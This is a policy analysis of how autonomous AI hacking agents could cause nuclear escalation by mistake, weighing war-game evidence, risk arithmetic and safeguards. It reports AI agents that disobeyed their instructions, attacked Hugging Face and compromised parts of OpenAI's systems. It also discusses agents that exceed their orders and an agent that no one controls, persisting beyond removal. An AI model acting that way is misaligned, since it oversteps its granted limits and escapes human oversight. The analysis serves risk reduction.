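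An agent run by a state is the most likely to reach a nuclear-related network, but that state has good reason to be careful, and its rival can telephone it. According to the March report, the United States and China are likely to be better than most at recognising which of a rival's systems are connected to nuclear forces. States with weaker intelligence services are more likely to affect such a system by accident.

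A government that knows a rival's nuclear forces well may still act without restraint. Russia knows a great deal about NATO's nuclear forces but was willing to cause wide collateral damage with its NotPetya cyberattack. A government whose AI agent had strayed might also hesitate to admit it, because doing so would expose the operation and confirm the rival's suspicions.

Criminals have less reason to avoid nuclear-related systems and may not recognise them. They are unlikely to get into an isolated network, but they could disrupt a commercial service that armed forces also use. The criminals' government could then truthfully deny responsibility, but a guilty government would also deny it. Russia's denials would be especially hard to believe because its intelligence services sometimes work with criminals.

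In the March report's illustrative timeline, only the United States and China could afford the first HACCAs. Other states, and possibly organised criminals, would follow one to three years later. After three to seven years, a technically skilled person might need only a few thousand dollars for one. The early stages could go faster, since open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones.

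An agent that nobody controlled would be the hardest of these threats to deal with, because no government could promise that it would stop. It is also the least likely in the near future. According to the March report, early HACCAs will probably struggle to keep themselves running without an owner, and may stop before they do much damage.

If an AI agent did establish itself on computers in many countries, removing it could take years, as it has with some large networks of hijacked machines. The threat of retaliation, which restrains governments, might not deter it.

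The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached this point. They disobeyed their instructions, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers, and a large share stopped when their test runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later deactivated the main model. But its control was far from complete. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems after the period covered by their investigation ended on 13 July.

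### Would states not keep such agents under tight control?

Because a nuclear war could destroy it, a government has strong reasons to restrict its AI agents. It could forbid them to enter nuclear networks, require a person to approve each important step, and build in a way to shut them down. Some past cyber operations had similar limits. Stuxnet's developers programmed it to erase itself in 2012, and the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign still approved the most important steps themselves. Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters of newer kinds of AI for high-risk tasks such as nuclear operations.

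This objection is convincing for peacetime operations by experienced intelligence services, but it is weaker where the rival's nuclear and conventional forces share networks. A ban on entering nuclear systems works only if the agent or its owner can recognise such systems, and states keep their details secret.

Requiring human approval also has drawbacks. The March report points out that people who help run an operation make it easier to trace, which gives a state a reason to let its agents act alone. A mistake would matter most inside an isolated network, but an agent that could run there would have the least supervision, because approval might not be possible.

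Written instructions would not be enough, since the Hugging Face agents had instructions and broke them. A military could train its agents to be more obedient, and Claude Opus 5.5's clean record in Vaid's experiments suggests that models can differ greatly in how well they obey. But one model's record on programming problems is not a sound basis for trusting an agent inside a rival's military network.

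Governments may also loosen their restrictions under pressure. Horowitz and colleagues argue that states will accept riskier automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate, and that they will accept more autonomy in conventional forces than in nuclear ones. A state losing a conventional war might therefore give its agents more freedom against the enemy's conventional networks, including some that also serve nuclear forces.

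Acton wants the president to decide personally on any American cyber operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear forces. This rule would make a planned intrusion less likely, but it would not stop an agent that strayed into a nuclear network during an operation somebody more junior had approved.

A rival also cannot see what restrictions an agent is under. If Russian officers found an American agent in a warning network, they could not know that its owner had forbidden it to alter anything. Washington would have to convince them of this while admitting that the agent had already gone where it was not supposed to go.

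## How likely is escalation, judging by past cyber operations and war games?

Any single cyber operation is very unlikely to cause serious escalation, judging by the decades rival states have spent breaking into each other's networks. But that record is a poor guide to what would happen if a government found an intruder in its warning or command systems during a crisis, because no such case is public. War games offer some evidence of how people might behave, but most of it concerns what they would do with a cyber weapon of their own.

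### Decades of hacking without a war

None of the hundreds of cyber incidents between hostile states has led to war, according to *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan, 2022). North Korea has carried out at least four major attacks on South Korea, including one in 2013 that disrupted financial and media companies across the country. Each time, South Korean officials did little more than state or hint that North Korea was responsible. After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, the Obama administration expelled 35 diplomats, closed two Russian facilities and imposed sanctions, but reportedly rejected plans to hack Russia in return.

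Governments have also hacked rivals instead of bombing them. In the summer of 2019, Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump called off military strikes, citing the risk to civilians, and the United States reportedly disrupted Iranian computer systems instead.

More frequent cyber operations have not obviously led to escalation. In 2018 the Pentagon began to disrupt hostile hackers more often, including on foreign networks. Many experts expected this to cause escalation, but by 2022 it had not. The known targets included a Russian propaganda organisation and a ransomware gang, so the policy did not test what happens when hackers reach a rival's nuclear forces.

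Studies of many operations also support the sceptics. A Cato Institute paper on cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 found that few were aggressive and concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks". *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) used simulations and surveys and found that hacking gave leaders a way to avoid military force.

The strongest single example is NotPetya, which Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, call the most destructive cyberattack in history. In 2017 Russia released malware that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, with victims including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. The United States and six allies did not formally blame Russia until February 2018. A White House official promised to "impose consequences", but the only visible ones were sanctions on a limited number of people, some of them for other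 Russian operations. Lonergan and Lonergan accept that there may also have been a secret response, but found no sign that the dispute had escalated.

Michael Fischerkeller, a cyber strategy researcher, argued that NATO might have reacted differently during a military confrontation with Russia. In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), a published exchange of views, he wrote that governments may treat such an attack as a costly accident in quieter times, but would be more inclined to invoke the alliance's promise of collective defence during a confrontation.

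### Why hacking rarely escalates, and the nuclear exception

Lonergan and Lonergan give four reasons for the restraint. Cyber operations are secret and deniable, so both governments can avoid a public showdown. Serious attacks are hard to prepare, and their results are unpredictable. The damage is usually limited and temporary. Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for instance, disrupted service for only a few hours. And a state secretly reading a rival's messages may not want to lose that access by launching an attack.

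AI agents mainly weaken the argument about preparation, because they make preparation easier. They may also weaken the argument about secrecy if they take conspicuous steps that nobody ordered. They have less effect on the arguments about limited damage and the value of continued spying.

Lonergan and Lonergan make an exception for systems that nuclear and conventional weapons depend on, including nuclear command. The direct effect of an intrusion might still be small, but a state could respond forcefully if it feared losing the use of its weapons. They think such a response is more likely once a war has begun.

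A covert intrusion into nuclear systems may be unlikely to cause escalation. In *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, published in War on the Rocks early in the war in Ukraine, Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo point out that nuclear systems are hard to enter and that an intruder would try to stay hidden. For escalation to follow, Russia would have to discover the intrusion at exactly the wrong moment. Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo worry more about an operation that a government wants its rival to see, such as a demonstration meant to deter Russia from using nuclear weapons, because Russia could mistake it for an attack.

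Russia has shown how sensitive it is about such systems. In March 2022, a hacker group claimed to have shut down the control centre of Russia's space agency. Russia denied the claim but warned that a cyberattack on its satellites would justify war.

Some researchers who doubt the wider fears about hacking still worry about its use in nuclear crises. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, write that people routinely exaggerate cyberwar, yet argue that attacks on nuclear command during a standoff could make war more likely. Fischerkeller accepts that states have shown restraint in everyday competition but says there is no evidence that this restraint holds in military crises. Researchers therefore disagree mostly about how far one can generalise from peacetime.

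Even in peacetime, a record of incidents without war can rule out only fairly large risks of escalation. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 300 serious incidents. If each had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the chance of no war would be only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be about 74 per cent. The absence of war is therefore good evidence against the higher risk but almost no evidence against the lower one.

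### A war game with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people might use cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis. Between 2018 and 2020 they ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included students, military officers, technology workers and policy experts, and 71 per cent were American.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary country with nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario and chose from a list of 16 actions, such as diplomacy, air strikes and nuclear attack.

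The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Teams in the second learned from intelligence that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. Teams in the third had both the weapon and the weakness, and teams in the fourth had neither.

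None of the teams with only a weakness used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of being disarmed drives countries to strike first.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second imply that about eight of 97 teams did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, all eight would have had it less than 1 per cent of the time. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is less reliable, because it comes from about five teams in one group and three in the other.

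Most teams that had the cyber weapon wanted to use it. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with only the weapon did so, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a weakness. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon also planned an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that players' overconfidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous than their fear of the enemy's. The instructions described the weapon and their own side's weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. Many also thought hacking was less provocative than other attacks.

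Having the cyber weapon also encouraged teams to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable or destroy those forces. Of these, 20 relied solely on a cyberattack against nuclear command, 19 combined one with other attacks such as air strikes, and four did not include one.

AI agents could worsen this overconfidence. A leader who hears that an agent has taken over a simulated company network might expect similar success against a rival's nuclear command, even though nobody has publicly tested an agent there.

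Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that knowing about it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

But other teams tried to get around the weakness by handing launch decisions to junior commanders or to machines. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under such an order, commanders could start a nuclear war over an intrusion by a third country or a stray AI agent.

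### What the game leaves out

A war game can show how people reason about a crisis that has never happened, and random assignment helps isolate the effect of the cyber weapon. But the results cannot predict how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, because the players knew that nobody would die and only 16 per cent of them had nuclear expertise.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon very powerful. They consider such a weapon unlikely unless a country has a highly centralised command network with very few backups. Each team also made only one set of decisions per scenario, with no live opponent whose responses could calm or worsen the crisis.

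The two countries were equally strong, which may have made restraint easier. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* suggests that a small nuclear power such as North Korea might need only a "small nudge" to strike first if it feared losing control of its weapons. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively if a fatal attack on important strategic targets appears to be coming.

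The game is least informative about how people would interpret an unexpected intrusion. Players read about the weakness in their briefing and had time to discuss it at length, since the two scenarios took about three hours in all. They did not have to work out why a screen had gone blank or decide within minutes whether an intruder was a spy, so the vulnerable teams' caution is only weak evidence that officers would be cautious in those situations.

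The games also ended in May 2020, before AI agents could break into networks on their own. The cyber weapon worked only if a team chose to use it, so the results cannot show how leaders would handle an agent that had exceeded its orders.

### What would have to go wrong

For an intrusion to cause serious escalation by mistake, it has to reach a system that matters to nuclear forces, and the victim has to notice it or suffer some effect during a crisis. The victim then has to misread the intrusion, with nobody correcting the mistake in time. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

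There is no public case of an AI agent reaching a nuclear command or warning network. The Viasat attack showed that shared systems are easier to reach, though the service it disrupted is not known to carry nuclear orders.

It is unclear whether the victim would notice an intrusion. Pentagon testers once worked inside a weapon system for weeks without anyone noticing, while AISI took three days to discover what its agents were doing. A well-hidden intrusion may cause no crisis, but a failed data link could alarm officers even if they never found the intruder.

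According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, the Pentagon defines a crisis as a situation serious enough for the president or defense secretary to consider committing military forces. Such crises between nuclear powers are rare. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that cyber operations can relieve tension in calmer periods. But when war seems likely anyway, leaders may be tempted to use them early because they work best as a surprise.

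Most cyberattacks require an earlier intrusion to prepare them, as Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*. A government that discovers spying in its systems could therefore plausibly mistake it for preparation for an attack, and has some reason to fear one. A state that correctly detected such preparations could also decide to strike first. Real cases of misreading are scarce, although American officials wrongly blamed Iraq for a computer break-in in 1998.

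In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised false missile warnings within minutes because the sensors showed no attack. Investigating a cyber intrusion usually takes much longer. Governments took weeks or months to publicly blame Russia for the Viasat and NotPetya attacks.

Even an uncorrected mistake might not lead to nuclear use. In the war game's second scenario, 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, but only about 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. An alert, a threat or a conventional strike is more likely, though each could cause further misunderstandings.

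### Small chances and many operations

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose an operation against a military network has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a nuclear-related system. If it does, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the victim notices or suffers an effect, and a 1 in 20 chance that this happens in a crisis. There is then a 1 in 10 chance that the victim misreads it, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody corrects the mistake in time. Multiplying all five gives a 1 in 2 million chance of escalation per operation.

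A state that ran 100 operations a year would face about a 1 in 20,000 chance of escalation each year. If AI agents let it run 5,000, the chance would rise to about 1 in 400, even though each operation would be no more dangerous than before.

Simply multiplying the probabilities of the steps is misleading, however, because a crisis affects several steps at once. Defenders search their networks more carefully, so they are more likely to find an intruder. Leaders expect an attack, so they are more likely to misread what the defenders find, and they have less time to discover the mistake.

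Suppose that in a crisis the chance that the target notices the intrusion or suffers an effect doubles to 2 in 10, and the chances of misreading it and of failing to correct the mistake each triple to 3 in 10. The risk per operation would then be 18 times higher (2 × 3 × 3), or 9 in a million.

| Assumption | 100 operations a year | 5,000 operations a year |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis does not affect the other steps | 0.005% a year | 0.25% a year |
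| A crisis makes three other steps more likely | 0.09% a year | 4.4% a year |

These annual figures assume that crises are spread evenly across operations, but many operations would take place during the same crisis. Suppose one year in 20 is a crisis year and all of that year's operations fall within the crisis. With 5,000 operations a year, the average annual risk of escalation drops from 4.4 to about 3 per cent, but all of it falls in the crisis year, when the chance of escalation is about 59 per cent. A state could therefore run thousands of operations for years without escalation and wrongly conclude that they carried little risk.

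A factor that affects both the chance of an intrusion and the chance that it escalates can also make escalation less likely overall. Governments might suspend their riskiest operations in a crisis, and an agent skilled enough to enter a well-defended network might also be good at staying hidden.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these steps, so the totals are not forecasts. If all five guesses were three times too high, the estimated risk per operation would be 243 times too high (3⁵). The effect of running more operations depends less on the guesses. Running 50 times as many operations brings roughly 50 times the risk, as long as the total risk stays small and each operation is as dangerous as before.

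## Which safeguards exist, and which of the dangers do they cover?

The best-known safeguard, a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, does little against an intruder, because the human may be relying on information the intruder has changed. Independent sensors, backup communications and longer decision times help more, and a government can adopt them without a treaty. The hardest danger to cover is that a government will misread an intrusion. The most useful measure against this would be a promise not to enter one another's nuclear networks, but the United States has no public agreement of this kind with Russia or China.

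The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Safeguard | False warnings | Lost communications | Misread intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges of human control | Slight help | None | None |
| Fail-safe reviews and cyber assessments | Helps if repairs follow | Helps if repairs follow | Slight help |
| Independent sensors | Strong help | Helps if one sensor fails | Slight help |
| Non-digital backups | Slight help | Strong help | Some help |
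| Longer decision time | Strong help | Some help | Slight help |
| Promises not to hack nuclear command | Some help | Some help | Strong help, if states keep them |
| Hotlines | Some help | Slight help | Some help |
| Limits on access to AI models | Slight help | Some help | Some help |
| Approval rules for military agents | Slight help | Some help | Some help |

Several things have to go wrong before an intrusion causes escalation, so the effects of safeguards that work at different points multiply. If three safeguards each halved the chance of a different step, the overall risk would fall to an eighth of its original level (½ × ½ × ½). But a crisis could weaken all three at once, for example if leaders stopped taking calls, loosened the rules for their agents and had less time to decide.

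### Promises to keep a human in control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had sought such a statement for a couple of years, according to Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he counts the appearance of the same sentence in both governments' accounts of the meeting as a win, but says he "wouldn't call it an agreement".

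The American, British and French pledges go further than the US–China sentence. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and Britain and France have adopted similar wording. "Informing" includes the work of warning crews. Under the US–China sentence, software could assess a warning by itself, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

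Congress included a policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it provides that the use of AI should not compromise these safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the need for human action to carry out a president's decision. These protections mostly concern orders sent to the forces. They do much less to protect warning data sent to the president, and they restrict only the AI that the United States uses.

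A government could therefore keep all these promises and still launch by mistake. Suppose an intruder puts a false attack on a warning centre's screens. An officer reports it, advisers discuss it, and the president orders retaliation. Humans make every decision, but they act on false information. People were also in control in November 1979, when a simulated attack sent bomber crews to their planes.

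The wider wording gives some protection, because an officer who must help assess a warning can telephone a radar station and ask what its radar shows. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* argues that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. Those conditions would help against errors in a military's own AI, but officers facing an intruder would also need a source of information that the intruder could not have reached.

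The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists intrusion among the weaknesses of AI systems that could lead to unintended nuclear use. But as a remedy it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it urges nuclear states to publish policies showing how they would ensure this.

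The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to NC3.

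Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, similarly told ChinaTalk that AI will greatly improve early warning and that banning it throughout NC3 would be "profoundly wrong". His argument is reasonable, since better detection could prevent false alarms. It also explains why governments have preferred promises about the final decision, which leave them free to use AI in every step before it.

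The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. In October 2026 the UN also launched an initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported.

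Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France also discussed their nuclear doctrines in New York in October 2026, but none of their governments has described the outcome, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps to manage those risks. Still, the United States and China had held no formal nuclear arms control meeting since November 2023, and the United States had broken off strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

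Pledges to keep humans in control of launch decisions are easy to make, and other countries cannot verify them. They may still be worth having because they discourage states from automating those decisions and give diplomats something to build on. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's pledge "a valuable first step". *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may be easier to reach than other agreements on nuclear weapons or AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

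### Reviews that look for flaws before an intruder does

A fail-safe review comprehensively examines a state's nuclear systems for anything that could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the defence act for the 2022 fiscal year, Congress ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that combines warning data, with a specific focus on cyber risks. The review ended in 2024, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the findings.

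An American review in the early 1990s, led by the former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, suggests that such reviews can lead to real changes. The Navy later fitted its missile submarines with locks, so that a crew could not launch without a code from outside the submarine. The locks make unauthorised use less likely, but they also make an authorised launch depend on one more message getting through.

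Federal law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, much as the Defense Science Board urged in 2017. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 added a requirement to develop and carry out a "threat-driven" cyber defence for NC3. Scharre and Depp write that the department is already bringing AI into this work.

Reviews and assessments could reduce false warnings and lost communications by exposing a shared computer or a single cable that several supposedly separate systems depend on. They help less with misread intrusions, though a review could test whether officers know what to do when they find an intruder. Because the findings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has repaired the flaws, and rivals gain no reassurance from them. A written list of flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

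On 17 September 2026 Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), she argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. She also points out that few developers of advanced AI understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI.

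Her main concern is AI that governments adopt, for example in intelligence analysis and targeting, so such a review would not automatically examine intruding agents. It could easily include them, because reviewers would have to trace how information reaches decision-makers in either case. No government appears to have responded publicly to the call by early December 2026.

Williams raised fail-safe reviews again the day before the Shenzhen summit. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), she listed them and better crisis communications between Washington and Beijing among the outcomes she hoped for. The leaders' statement, as the Arms Control Association describes it, contained neither.

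Unofficial talks have gone further. On 9 and 10 November, former American officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing and worked on principles for such reviews, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Everyone took part in a personal capacity. APLN and its European counterpart have also held workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. These meetings do not show that any of those governments has begun a review.

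Supporters of stronger national safeguards stress that a government can adopt them without waiting for its rivals. In a joint statement, the European Leadership Network (2026) and its partners say these safeguards require no "negotiation, treaty, or verification". That is an advantage when relations are poor, but it also means that nobody can hold a government to its promise to adopt them.

### Sensors, backups and time

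Independent sensors are the strongest protection against a spoofed warning, and the United States is adding many more satellites. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon sought $3.5 billion in ordinary funding for space-based missile warning and tracking in fiscal year 2026 and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate law. An Air Force official described the eventual network, in low and medium orbits, as "proliferated and resilient".

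A larger satellite fleet can survive the loss of several satellites, so it helps against blinded sensors. It does not by itself add a second kind of evidence, so radars with a separate route for their data would still be necessary. Keeping the data separate takes time and money, and it conflicts with the military's wish to combine everything into a single picture.

Backups that do not depend on digital networks mainly help when communications fail. They include voice reports, printed codes and aircraft that can take over from command posts on the ground. A leader who knows there is another way to send an order has less reason to send it early. Discovering an intruder in the main network is also less frightening if the forces can work without that network.

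The Navy's E-6B aircraft, an existing backup that will eventually need replacing, relays orders to submarines and can also launch land-based missiles from the air. Its successor will only relay orders to submarines. The Air Force is planning a separate aircraft for the other missions, and Congress withheld some of the Air Force's funds until it submitted a plan for buying one.

Older methods are slower, crews need regular practice with them, and an officer cannot verify a handwritten message as quickly as an encrypted one. Relying on junior officers to pass on orders also brings the risks of delegation that Acton described.

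A leader with more time to decide could wait to see whether any missiles landed. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls on nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. He heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such changes.

Waiting would mainly endanger missiles in fixed silos, many of which might not survive. A government could accept this if it trusted its submarines, but one with few survivable weapons might feel less secure and sooner disperse them or delegate the authority to launch them. If states keep missiles off alert in peacetime, putting them back on alert during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

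Extra time offers less protection against misreading an intrusion. Waiting for an attack to end might give a president another hour, but investigators can take weeks to establish who entered a network and why. Leaders would therefore have to accept not knowing in the meantime. A public policy of not responding to an intrusion with nuclear weapons would make that easier, though it might also weaken deterrence against a severe attack on NC3.

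AI might lengthen decision time as well as shorten it. Vaddi suggests that faster detection could leave a president a few more minutes to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that AI will instead speed up events until people have to rely on it to keep up. Both could happen, since faster detection helps little if the military uses the extra minutes to prepare more options.

Kimball also proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would prevent AI in command systems from taking actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. These could restrain a faulty program inside the military's own network, but would not necessarily stop an outside intruder from misleading people. Designers would also have to ensure that a firebreak could not block a legitimate order.

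### Promises not to hack nuclear command

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that nuclear powers agree not to intrude into one another's nuclear command and control. If states kept the agreement, an intrusion into a warning network would probably be an accident or the work of a criminal or a third country, so leaders would have less reason to read it as preparation for an attack. The agreement would not limit the consequences if they misread it anyway.

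States could promise not to disrupt or alter nuclear systems but remain free to spy on them. This would be easier to agree on, but it would do little to reduce the risk of misreading an intrusion, because the victim often cannot tell espionage from sabotage. A ban on all intrusion would help much more, but intelligence agencies would have to give up sources they may value highly.

Those sources can be stabilising, because a government that can see that its rival is not preparing an attack may be calmer in a crisis. Losing them would matter more now that New START has expired, because that treaty provided for inspections and data exchanges, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The United States would also lose information that helps it plan to destroy enemy missiles before launch. Critics of such plans, and certainly Russia and China, would regard this as a benefit.

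A ban on these intrusions would also be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot examine every computer a rival might use for hacking, and no state would let foreigners search its warning network for intruders. The only practical check is for each state to monitor its own systems.

That check is weak but not useless. Suppose defenders find one intrusion in ten. A state that breaks the promise once has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, but if it makes ten separate intrusions, the chance that defenders find at least one is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The victim would still have to establish who was responsible, and might not want to reveal how it knew. A state that used AI agents to make many more attempts would run a greater risk of exposure, unless the agents were also better at hiding.

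In September 2015 the United States and China promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions over the following year, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The episode suggests that an unverified agreement can change behaviour for a time, although a reorganisation of China's military hackers and other causes may explain part of the fall.

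A promise not to hack nuclear systems would be harder to write because some satellites carry both nuclear orders and conventional military traffic. If the promise covered every satellite that carries nuclear orders, it would also protect the conventional traffic on those satellites, and a state could shield more of its conventional forces by giving them a nuclear task. If it covered only systems used solely for nuclear missions, it would leave out the shared ones, where a mistake is most likely.

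A state could, on its own, keep out of systems it knows to be purely nuclear, or end old intrusions whose value no longer justifies the risk. Its rival would not know about this restraint and so would not be much reassured, but it would have fewer intrusions to find.

### Hotlines and shared warnings

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried written text instead of speech, which reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. A hotline can help leaders explain a false warning or an unexpected alert, but it cannot restore contact with a country's own forces.

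A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each country to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is broad enough to cover an intrusion by an AI agent, though the drafters did not have AI agents in mind. The agreement has no end date, but China is not a party to it.

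In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about serious cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia did not admit responsibility, which shows a limit of hotlines, since delivering a message does not make it believable.

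A working hotline offers little protection if leaders choose not to use it. On 20 November 2024, the day after Russia published its revised nuclear doctrine, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that the Russian and American presidents had a special secure line with video. Reuters reported that he said it was not in use. This did not mean that the equipment was broken or that every other channel had closed, and Presidents Trump and Putin have since talked by telephone.

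China has been slower to answer calls in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Beijing sometimes shows displeasure by refusing to talk, so a better hotline to its leaders would not solve the whole problem.

Attackers could also disrupt a crisis link or imitate a leader on it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California research organisation, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or containing conflict (Institute website; Murphy 2026, *Two Black Boxes*). More robust equipment would help if ordinary networks failed, but it would have to be simple enough for several rival governments to inspect and trust, and each would still worry that the others might use it to deceive.

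Shared data can be more useful than a conversation when a missile warning is false. Russian officers sat with Americans at a centre in Colorado at the end of 1999, in case the year-2000 computer problem caused a false alarm. The following year the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow to exchange warning data, but it never opened. The plan stalled over taxes and legal liability, and relations later worsened.

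Advance notice of missile tests is a more modest safeguard and has lasted longer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the United States and China to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, as the United States and Russia, and Russia and China, have already agreed to do. The notice has to reach radar crews as well as a ministry, as the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident showed. Advance notice would not prevent a spoofed warning, but it would remove one source of genuine confusion.

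### Limits on AI agents and the people who use them

AI companies can restrict who uses their most capable models, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. They can also watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures are most useful against criminals and smaller states, which might otherwise disrupt a commercial satellite service that armed forces share. They do not stop a government that has its own model or has contracted to use one without the usual filters.

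Access limits also do not last long, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. That delay may be enough for a satellite company to repair its software, but it is very little time for a military that takes a decade to replace its command systems. The limits can hinder defence too, since a small company or a poorer country may be unable to get the model that would find its flaws before an attacker does.

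A state could get around these safeguards by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes five levels of protection. The highest should withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. It would require strict isolation, tight control over staff and probably help from national security agencies, all of which make research slower and more expensive. Protection against theft would not stop a country from using an equally good model it had trained itself.

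The main safeguard for agents used by militaries is the person who approves their use. Acton has proposed that the president personally decide on operations directly affecting foreign nuclear forces, which would force someone to weigh the diplomatic risk as well as the intelligence gain. American policy has at times moved toward less presidential control. In 2018 the first Trump administration adopted a classified directive that reportedly let the Pentagon approve more cyber operations without going through the White House.

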